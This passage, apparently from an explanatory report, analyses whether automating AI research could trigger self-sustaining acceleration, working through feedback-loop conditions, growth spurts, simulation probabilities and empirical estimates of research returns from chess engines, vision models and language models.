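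The people still doing research also need an incentive to continue. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which each innovation replaces the last and requires two stages, only one of which machines can do. As machines get faster at their stage, each innovation earns money for a shorter time before it is replaced. In the extreme case, private returns to human research fall to zero and innovation stops. This objection seems weaker for a laboratory that replaces its own models and wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

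### Three links instead of one

Psi combines two different links: better algorithms have to produce more capable AI, and more capable AI has to add to research. Cunningham and colleagues separate them, because researchers would measure them in different ways. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here C is the capability of AI. The elasticity $ε_{C,A}$ measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and $ε_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to capability. Psi is the product of the two. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.3 per cent, psi is 0.6 and r must be above 1.67 for progress to speed itself up.

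The product doesn't depend on the scale used for capability. If capability were measured by the square of the same score, 1 per cent more efficiency would raise it by 4 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability would raise research effort by 0.15 per cent, so psi would still be 0.6. The individual links do depend on the scale, so it makes no sense to multiply figures for the two links that come from different benchmarks.

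The effect of efficiency on capability is the easier link to measure. If better algorithms work like extra training compute, this effect can be estimated from the known relation between training compute and capability. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help mainly at large scale, which casts doubt on this shortcut.

The response of research effort to capability is harder. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AI researchers. If the number grows as capability to the power γ (gamma), then

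$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma\,S_K$$

where $S_K$ is the share of the research budget that goes on running AI researchers. This is the share *s* again, on the assumption that the laboratory spends its money efficiently. The simpler condition, r times *s* above 1, is the special case in which doubling efficiency is worth exactly twice as many AI researchers. If it is worth more, a laboratory could pass the threshold with a smaller share. Suppose r is 2 and AI accounts for 30 per cent of research effort. The product is 0.6 if a 1 per cent gain in efficiency is worth 1 per cent more AI researchers, but 1.2 if it is worth 2 per cent more.

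AI can also look for ways to run AI with less compute, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop and add its strength to that of the loop through capability. The sum can exceed 1 even when neither loop does alone. In their rough calibration, the main loop's strength is below 1 for now but seems to be rising.

### Growth spurts

The condition applies to a particular moment. If the elasticities later fall, the product can drop below 1, which ends the self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. They think spurts are very likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

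A training process might have two steps, each using 50 units of compute, where AI is good at improving one step but can't help with the other. If AI makes its step ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Another tenfold gain on the same step reduces the total only to 50.5. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in that step raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent, but the effect falls to less than 0.1 per cent after the first tenfold gain and about 0.01 per cent after the second. Overall progress can therefore almost stop even while AI keeps improving its step as fast as before, or faster.

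Hard ceilings have the same effect. For example, if a low-level program that carries out calculations on a chip already uses 50 per cent of the chip's theoretical capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go. Every approach presumably has some physical limit, and r will fall as progress nears it, but nobody knows how far away the limits are.

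Whether spurts stay small depends on which parts of the work AI can improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check. A laboratory can find out within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may have to train a large model to learn whether a new model architecture is better. A spurt that starts with the easily checked work would stall once the remaining work becomes the bottleneck, and a new one could start if AI then learned to do that work too.

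If progress accelerated while staff and chips stayed fixed, that would show that the product of the elasticities was above 1 at the time. This would be important evidence, but it wouldn't prove that an intelligence explosion had begun. Predicting how long the acceleration would last would also require knowing which elasticity was falling and how quickly.

### Narrow skills and broad ones

The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at law, medicine or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which contribute to algorithmic progress, from *broad* ones, which determine AI's effect on the economy. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the condition for efficiency to accelerate.

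For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, they must keep responding strongly enough to gains in efficiency. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency doubles from 1 to 2. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises broad capability by 0.5 per cent throughout, the growth rate of broad capability also doubles, from 0.5 to 1. But if the response falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over the same period, the growth rate of broad capability drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Research inside the laboratory would then be speeding up while its products improved more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues use the term *superelasticity* for the rate at which this response changes as efficiency rises.

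Progress might well become less responsive to additional research. Computers can automatically score a program's speed or check a mathematical proof, so they can generate unlimited practice material for these tasks. For many other kinds of work, good examples are scarce and people disagree about what a good result is, so better algorithms may run short of data to learn from. Progress would then be very uneven, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow improvement in fields where results are harder to judge.

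Narrow gains could still lead to broad ones. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data everywhere else. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but they don't rule out such spillovers.

Even a broadly intelligent AI might not speed up growth across the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while others remain essential and hard to improve. Output then depends on the remaining tasks. Since the Second World War, computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster, while power plants, constrained by the laws of thermodynamics, have improved modestly. Economic growth hasn't accelerated. Growth would be rapid if the superintelligence could also speed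 up innovation in physical work, but natural laws may limit that innovation.

Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck in which slow tasks hold back research in each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. In the revised version of their review, Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating research alone may not transform economic growth, although it would speed up a transformation that came from automating production.

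## How far would progress run before a weak feedback loop faded?

When AI does the research and rψ is below 1, progress slows over time, but automating AI research could still make a large difference. The threshold at rψ = 1 only determines whether the growth rate rises or falls after automation. How much progress occurs before the fade depends on how high the growth rate starts and how quickly it drops.

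Eth and Davidson work through such a case in the Forethought paper that contains their toy model. Suppose automated researchers take one month to double AI software for the first time. As in the toy model, each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, so ψ is 1. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the one before, but with twice as many researchers it takes 1.35 times as long. If r is 3, each doubling takes 1.26 times as much work and 0.63 times as long.

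| Doubling of software | Days if r is 0.7 | Days if r is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | about 74 |

With r at 0.7, software would improve 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson put the current yearly gain in AI capacity at very roughly 64-fold (16-fold from software and 4-fold from training compute). So the weak loop would nearly match today's pace for a year with no new chips, and it would start from AI that can already do all of AI research. The second year would bring only about two more doublings, compared with the four a year that software progress now provides. If r stayed at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 82 days.

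They also try a far faster start, in which the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings as much progress as about five years at the present rate, the second year about one and a half years' worth, and the third about one.

### A simulation of fully automated research

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assigns probabilities to these outcomes. Its scenario begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's chips stay fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

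The equation behind the simulation is $g_A = k\,A^{\lambda\psi-\beta}$ again, so each doubling of software takes $2^{\beta-\lambda\psi}$ times as long as the last. (What they call *r* is the product rψ, the strength of the loop, because they have already marked it down for the limited effect of labour when chips are fixed.) They draw values at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
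|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Strength of the loop (rψ) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Response of progress to more parallel labour (λψ) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in research labour. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, labour counts for half of research input, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of about 15. An earlier project interviewed five AI researchers, who gave overall speed-ups of 2 to 20, which Davidson and Houlden convert to about 10 for software alone. They settled on a median of 8, partly because weaker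 AI systems will have made the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

None of these sources is strong evidence. The interviewees were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, and the calculation assumes that extra labour can keep making up for a lack of chips. The speed-up could also be smaller if AI thinks quickly but gains new skills only when a laboratory trains the next model.

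Starting speed matters a great deal, even for loops below the threshold. The next table applies Davidson and Houlden's equation to three weak loops, with λψ at 0.3 and each loop's strength held constant. They assume that before automation, software doubled every three months and supplied half of all AI progress, so eight doublings count as one year of overall progress.

| Strength of the loop (rψ) | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
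|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.7 | 0.8 years | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.9 | 0.9 years | 3.0 years | 7.5 years |

*Years of overall AI progress in the first 12 months, from software alone*

A loop with a strength of 0.7 can therefore produce from less than one year to more than three and a half years of progress at the normal pace. In the middle case, software doubles 15.5 times in the first year, 6.3 times in the second and 4 times in the third, which is the pace before automation. The loop fades more slowly than in Eth and Davidson's example, where the strength is also 0.7. Each doubling takes 9 per cent longer than the last, compared with 35 per cent in their example, because progress responds less to the number of researchers. This weaker response reduces the boost from each new generation of AI, but for a given strength it also means that discoveries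 get harder more slowly.

A loop above the threshold doesn't guarantee dramatic progress in the first year either. A loop with a strength of 2 but an initial speed-up of only 2 yields about 1.9 years of progress in the first 12 months, even if software can improve without limit.

### How far away the limits of software are

With constant elasticities, Davidson and Houlden's median values would make software efficiency infinite after 11 months. They rule this out by putting a ceiling on efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency weakens the feedback loop by the same amount, chosen so that the loop's strength reaches zero at the ceiling.

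A feedback loop that starts at a strength of 1.2 falls below 1, where acceleration ends, after a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings. If training efficiency can still improve by 11 factors of ten, which is the median estimate, that point comes after a gain of nearly 70-fold. By then, the pace of progress has risen by no more than about a third. A loop that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72 per cent of the distance.

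To estimate how far progress could run, they compare AI training with human learning. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, thirty years of human learning take about 10²⁴. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸ calculations, so training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this factor between 100 and a million.

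Human learning isn't the limit either, and Davidson and Houlden list what could improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only material relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
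| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. The upper end was cut to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might have been counted twice. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten from matching human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

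This is the least reliable part of the simulation. The largest item assumes that a rule about how much data language models need also holds for brains, and Davidson and Houlden accept that it may not. The gains would also be much bigger than any on record. The best past example they cite is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years, for models of GPT-2's quality. How the feedback loop weakens as software approaches its limit is another guess. Its strength might collapse early if most of the remaining gains need huge experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

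Feedback loops above the threshold have ended before. In Forethought's example, a larger human population developed better farming methods, which fed a still larger population. The population doubling that began in the year 0 took about 1,100 years, and later ones took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has slowed since, mainly because families have had fewer children, a cause that a model of farming research would have left out.

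### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden obtain these probabilities:

| Overall AI progress, from software alone | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They would take at most one significant figure seriously. The 57 per cent is close to the chance that the loop starts above the threshold, which is about 58 per cent, but the two sets of cases only partly overlap. Some weak loops count towards the 57 per cent because their initial speed-up is high, and some strong ones don't because they start slowly.

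Ten years of progress in one year is less likely, because the limits would have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns would have to stay favourable until software is close to them. Thirty years of progress in one year would require about 30 orders of magnitude, or a new kind of AI that improves without large gains in effective compute.

Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects a gain of about this size to matter a great deal once AI is doing the research. In an interview with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, the host restated the argument as a claim that four or five more years of progress at the current pace would produce an AI that could do almost any job better than a person.

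Training time could slow the loop, since a laboratory can't release a new model every week if each takes three months to train. Davidson and Houlden model this by requiring training runs to become twice as fast whenever progress does, which uses up one doubling of software each time. In a loop with a strength of 2.5, the pace then doubles after six to seven doublings of software instead of five to six. This changes the probabilities by at most two percentage points.

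Another version lets AI speed up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, to account for the easy improvements that earlier systems will have made. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent, probably because this version also starts with a stronger loop and more distant limits. A reasonable change of assumptions can nearly double this figure, which is a good reason not to rely on it. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes.

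### If the stock of chips keeps growing

Holding chips fixed isolates the feedback, but laboratories would probably keep buying them. Research input then grows for two reasons, so $g_R = g_X + \psi g_A$, where $g_X$ is the growth that comes from people and chips. In the steady state $g_A = r\,g_R$, and substituting gives

$$g_A = \frac{r\,g_X}{1-r\psi}$$

A loop below the threshold therefore multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − rψ). This factor is 2 when rψ is 0.5, 3.3 when it is 0.7 and 10 when it is 0.9.

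Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* uses this factor and also accounts for a change in how research labour grows. It grows as fast as laboratories can hire before automation, and with the stock of chips afterwards, because chips run the AI researchers and train better ones. Davidson's quick best guess is that automation without a runaway loop would make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. He credits Greenblatt with pointing out that automation speeds up progress even if the loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

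This faster pace can last, whereas the burst in the simulation fades, but only while the number of chips keeps growing. If chip growth slows, software growth eventually slows in the same proportion, as it would without feedback. The acceleration is therefore still input-driven, although AI amplifies it.

The speedup from a weak loop also takes time to build up. Suppose the strength is 0.9, lambda is 0.5, and people and chips together triple every year. If the loop starts without an initial jump in research labour, software growth is 1.6 times its old rate after one year and 5 times after four. The investment boom might well end before growth got near the full factor of 10.

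### Constant and rising uplift

AI tools can also make researchers more productive by a fixed factor. Suppose they raise research input fourfold and that multiplier stays at four. Like a one-time increase in the research budget, this raises long-run efficiency by a factor of 4^r. If r is 1 and efficiency was tripling every year, the laboratory makes a one-time gain of ln 4/ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months, over its old course. The gain is about 8 months if r is 0.5 and 30 months if r is 2.

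The table shows how the gain arrives if lambda and beta are both 0.5 and other research input keeps growing as before.

| Year after the fourfold uplift | Efficiency gain during the year | Total lead at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.1-fold | 8 months |
| Second | 4.1-fold | 11 months |
| Third | 3.5-fold | 13 months |
| Long run | 3-fold | 15 months |

A laboratory that measured only its first year would find progress had sped up enormously. By the third year, most of that speedup would be gone, though AI would still make its researchers four times as productive.

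Feedback makes such a gain larger. If better software also increases research input, with ψ at 0.5 and r still at 1, the exponent rises from r = 1 to r/(1 − rψ) = 2. The same fourfold uplift then leaves efficiency 16 times higher, a lead of 30 months, though the lead still stops growing.

Uplift has to keep rising to produce a lasting increase in the growth rate. If it doubled every year and r were 1, efficiency would eventually grow at a constant sixfold a year instead of threefold. For progress to keep accelerating while other inputs grew steadily, uplift would have to rise by a larger factor each year, say twofold, then threefold, then fourfold. A single estimate that AI makes researchers four times as productive is consistent with all of these scenarios, so forecasters need repeated measurements of uplift, made the same way on successive models.

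## How large are the returns to AI software research?

Central estimates of r, the returns to research, range from about 0.8 to 3.5 for AI and related software. If doubling efficiency also doubles research input, acceleration sustains itself when r is above 1, and the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

The basic method uses the steady state of Jones's equation, in which

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

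If efficiency triples every year while research input doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. This method requires only two growth rates, but both are hard to measure, and their ratio equals r only if growth has reached a steady state.

### Measuring efficiency and research input

The simplest way to measure efficiency is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute each year's best method needs to reach it. According to Forethought, OpenAI researchers did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed to train a leading image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This figure covers one task at one level of performance, and efficiency may have grown at a different rate for other tasks or levels.

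For language models, Epoch AI instead fitted a single formula to a dataset of more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash, it is

$$L = \frac{a}{(N e^{\nu t})^{p}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{\delta t})^{q}}$$

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. Larger models and more text reduce the error. The formula assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing model size at a rate ν and the amount of text at a rate δ. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows at ν + δ.

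Epoch AI compared about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. In that version, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or grows about 2.7-fold a year, which most later work rounds to threefold. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year. The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and excludes *post-training enhancements*, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular role or giving it tools.

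Cunningham and colleagues measure research input with their spending-weighted average of staff and compute growth, adding AI labour as a third input. The weights make sense if a laboratory spends its money well, because the last dollar then achieves as much on chips as on salaries. They could also subtract price growth from the growth of total research spending, but no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets much cheaper every year and wages don't. Older studies usually avoid the problem by counting researchers.

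### Chess programs, image classifiers and equation solvers

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used 255 data points on its playing strength and converted gains in strength into gains in efficiency, meaning the reduction in computing time needed to play equally well. They measured research input by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran on the program each day.

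With this much data, they could find the values of lambda and beta that made the observed record most probable, while allowing for random variation and sudden jumps. One such jump came in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The best fit had a lambda of 0.39 and a beta of 0.48, so r was about 0.8. The standard error was 0.15, so the data don't rule out an r of 1.

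Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 per cent a year by its testing growth of 23 per cent gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. A likely reason for the difference is that Stockfish was far from its steady path. With a lambda of 0.39 and testing growing at 23 per cent a year, efficiency growth takes nearly eight years to close half of a small gap to its steady rate, and the record covers only about a decade.

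For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point, the average pace of improvement over the whole period. They measured research input by the number of people who had published on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

| Field and period | What the efficiency series measures | Doubling time | Ratio of growth rates | r (90 per cent interval) |
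|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Compute needed to reach a given performance in recognising images | 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Amount of practice a program needs to reach a given score in games and simulated physical tasks | 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers, 1997–2018 | Computing needed to find out whether a logical formula can be true | 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
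| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Computing needed to find the best plan under a set of linear constraints | 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

One data point can't determine lambda and beta, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. They started with a very wide range of possible values, with a 90 per cent interval for r from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it according to how well each value explained the observed gain. The intervals in the table are much narrower, but they depend on the assumptions that Jones's equation is correct and that the author counts measure research input well. Erdil and colleagues call the conclusions tentative because there is too little data to test either assumption.

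The highest r is for satisfiability solvers, a field with fairly slow progress. Their efficiency took two years to double, but the number of authors grew by only about 9 per cent a year, judging by the ratio in the table. The efficiency figure is also the least direct of the four. Erdil and colleagues derived it from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and another study's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

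Reinforcement learning is closer to modern AI, but its data series measures how many games a program must play to learn, not how much compute it uses. A program that learns from half as many games may use more compute per game, so compute efficiency may have grown more slowly than sample efficiency.

Computer vision is probably the best guide to language models among these fields, since it also involves training large neural networks. But the series measures the compute needed for training, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much compute each one uses once trained. Forethought reports that preliminary internal work at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models, but unpublished results deserve little weight.

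### Adjusting for post-training and new capabilities

Eth and Davidson think such figures understate r, because they measure the resources needed to do a fixed task and miss much of what makes newer AI more useful. In the Forethought paper, they adjust for post-training and methods that make a trained model run faster, and separately for new capabilities. Each adjustment might double r. After both, their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed.

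There is good evidence for the gains behind the first adjustment. According to one cited analysis, a single post-training innovation often improves results in a particular domain as much as using five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using 100 times. But r depends on how fast such gains accumulate. A fivefold gain spread over ten years adds only 0.16 a year to the growth rate of efficiency, compared with roughly 1.1 from pre-training alone. For r to double, the gains from post-training and from running models faster would have to keep compounding as fast as pre-training efficiency. The researcher count would also have to include the people who work on these gains already, or the adjustment would add their output without their effort.

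Cunningham and colleagues cite two newer estimates of growth for the whole process of building a model. Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, and Anson Ho, in an Epoch AI article of February 2026, estimates tenfold. Compared with threefold growth from pre-training, the lower figure would raise r by 14 per cent and the higher one would slightly more than double it. A doubling is therefore possible, but close to the top of the range.

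The second adjustment is harder to defend. Eth and Davidson argue that most of AI's growing economic value has come from things it couldn't do before, and that developers are more excited about a better model than about a cheaper one of the same quality. Both points seem right, but neither supports any particular number, so the factor of 2 is a judgement.

It may also count some gains twice. A laboratory can use higher training efficiency to train a larger and more capable model for the same money, and the elasticity psi is supposed to include that model's effect on research. Forethought avoids the problem by measuring software by its cognitive output, which in effect sets psi to 1. Multiplying Forethought's range of 1 to 4 by a psi above 1 would count the same capabilities again.

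Eth and Davidson also compare AI software with algorithms of all kinds. For problems with large datasets, the typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests an r of around 4. They rightly advise particular caution about this figure, because few programmers or graduates work on improving basic algorithms. An r that high wouldn't be unprecedented, since Davidson earlier estimated about 5 for AI chips, though that estimate may be somewhat too high.

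### Language models: an r of 1 or 2

Cunningham and colleagues apply the ratio directly to AI laboratories. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple every year, so r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The next table uses their method but varies both growth rates. Its last column assumes that staff double each year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's range for leading laboratories. It also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the latest annual increase in computing capacity reported in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If a third of spending goes on staff, research input grows about 2.4-fold a year.

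| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research input triples | r if research input grows 2.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI (2024), pre-training | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 |
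| Ho (February 2026), whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.7 |

With research input tripling, r is about 1 for Epoch AI's older estimate and about 2 for Ho's newer one. The uncertainty within Epoch AI's estimate is almost as large as the gap between the two, since its 95 per cent interval corresponds to values of r from 0.5 to 1.5.

Part of the disagreement is about what algorithmic progress means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three similar estimates: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a calculation of about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure measures the compute needed to train a model, the price-based figure measures the cost of using one, and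 Amodei's is an informed guess.

The rate of improvement also depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that for small training runs, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would have given. The figures for large runs are more relevant to forecasting research at leading laboratories, but they describe a period in which the scale of training kept rising.

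The two growth rates also cover different years. Epoch AI's efficiency estimate ends in 2023, the staff figures begin that year, and the latest compute figure is from 2026. Nobody outside the laboratories can measure recent efficiency growth well without better data on training compute since 2024.

AI labour has also become a research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose AI labour averaged 5 per cent of research spending over those months, while all other inputs grew at a rate that would triple them in a year. Total research input would then have grown by 0.75 in log units over the half-year, compared with 0.55 if AI labour had grown only as fast as the other inputs. In that case, leaving AI labour out would overstate r by more than a third. Cunningham and colleagues leave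 it out of their calibration because they don't know its share, which they think is still low.

### How a surge distorts the ratio

Dividing the growth rates also gives the wrong answer whenever progress is speeding up or slowing down. The size of the error follows from the transition equation:

$$\frac{\dot g_A}{g_A} = \lambda\,g_R - \beta\,g_A$$

Dividing by $\beta g_R$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = r - \frac{1}{\beta\,g_R}\,\frac{\dot g_A}{g_A}$$

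An observer calculates the ratio on the left, which equals r when efficiency growth is constant. The ratio underestimates r when efficiency growth is rising, because the last term is then positive, and overestimates r when efficiency growth is falling.

In the earlier example of a five-year surge, where r was 1 throughout, the ratio is 0.63 two years into the surge and 2.9 two years after it ends. An observer would conclude from the first figure that AI research couldn't sustain its own acceleration, and from the second that it easily could.

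Averaging over a longer period doesn't necessarily help. Over all five years of the surge, the ratio of the average growth rates is 0.67. The error also depends on lambda. By the end of the surge, the ratio is 0.99 if lambda and beta are both 1, but only 0.5 if they are both 0.1. Erdil and colleagues prove more generally that, if research input keeps rising, the ratio of average growth rates approaches the true r as lambda becomes large, but can be far from it when lambda is small.

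Research input at AI laboratories has surged for several years, so the ratio might well underestimate r there. Suppose efficiency growth rose from threefold to tenfold a year over three years, while research input tripled every year. The ratio at the end would be 2.1, but the true r would be about 2.5 with a beta of 0.5, or about 3.2 with a beta of 0.2.

But it isn't clear that such a rise happened. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training and the tenfold one the whole process, so part of the difference comes from the wider definition. If some of the acceleration came from AI labour that the researcher count misses, the error would go the other way. Cunningham and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that algorithmic progress was historically steady. That is reasonable for the years before 2023, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up research.

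Correcting the ratio requires a value for beta, which is hard to estimate when growth is steady. Erdil and colleagues show this with figures for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and research input rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data were about as informative about the separate values of lambda and beta as three independent observations. A surge breaks this pattern because research input suddenly grows faster, so it could help researchers estimate beta if laboratories published yearly figures for efficiency and research input.

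### Counting researchers

A count of researchers can be wrong in either direction. For a chess program, it could include only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who studies game-playing software. Narrow groups usually grow faster because they start from a lower base, and faster growth in the count makes r appear lower. Erdil and colleagues counted researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Judging by the ratio for that field, their number grew about 1.9-fold a year. Many were probably experienced researchers who had switched to the new method. If so, effective research input may have grown more slowly than the count, and r may be higher.

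A newcomer may also contribute less than an established researcher. If so, counting researchers overstates the growth of research input, and dividing by that growth understates r. Price changes cause a similar problem for studies that measure research by spending. When many laboratories compete for the same few experts, doubling the budget can raise salaries more than it raises the amount of research.

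It isn't certain that the usual count of researchers has anything to do with progress in the American economy. When Erdil and colleagues compared Jones's equation with a version in which research input had no effect, the difference in fit wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). Confidence in these estimates therefore has to come partly from outside the data, though the result doesn't show that research is useless, which would be hard to believe. The same test on the chess data gave stronger evidence of an effect (p = 0.004).

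### Leaving compute out

The most serious omission in the vision estimate is experimental compute. Between 2012 and 2022, the field gained both more researchers and far more computing power to test ideas. Training compute for notable AI models grew 4- to 5-fold a year over this period. If compute for experiments grew fourfold a year and counted for half of research input, total input grew about 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the number of researchers alone. The ratio for computer vision would then fall from 1.5 to 0.9, below the threshold.

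The half share is an assumption, but the direction of the error is clear as long as compute matters and grows faster than staff. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate, which is a reason to think that compute matters a great deal. If so, counting authors means crediting people with some progress that came from compute.

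The chess estimate is less open to this objection because it uses the number of tests as its research input, and running tests takes computing power. However, it leaves out programmers. It is the only estimate in the group that directly measures experiments and the only one with a central value below 1, but with a single case, this could easily be a coincidence.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues include compute in research input, which removes much of the problem. But they estimate its growth from the world's stock of AI chips, and a laboratory's compute for experiments may grow at a different rate.

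### Which fields attract research, and which ones get studied

People and money move towards fields that look promising, so fast progress can be a cause of growing research input as well as a result of it. Erdil and colleagues warn that their chess estimate could be too high or too low for this reason. If volunteers donated more computer time when Stockfish was improving quickly, testing would appear to contribute more to progress than it does. It would appear to contribute less if developers ran more tests to make up for a slowdown.

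The usual remedy is to find something that changes research input but has no other effect on progress. A power failure that shut down half the test computers for a month would work, as long as it didn't affect the programmers. Erdil and colleagues looked for a suitable source of variation and didn't find one.

Researchers are also more likely to measure progress in fields that have plenty of it, so the measured fields probably have a higher average r than software in general. In the survey of algorithms that Forethought uses, close to half of the families showed almost no gain in efficiency over several decades, even on large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. This selection effect matters less for estimates from language models themselves, where progress has been fast, and more if automated researchers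 have to turn to an approach with no track record yet.

### Returns that change over time

A single estimate of r averages over years in which the returns may have changed a lot. If r fell steadily from 2 to 0.8 over a decade, a study of the whole decade might report about 1.4, even though by the end the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself. The uncertainty interval around that estimate doesn't account for such a change, because the model used to produce it treats r as constant.

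Inventions also contributed very unequally to progress in language models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they measured at 2023 levels of compute, in log units, to replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. A study of a period that excluded the switch to transformers would therefore have found much slower progress and, for the same growth in research input, a much lower r. Whether the long-run figure applies to the next few years depends on how often inventions with such large effects occur.

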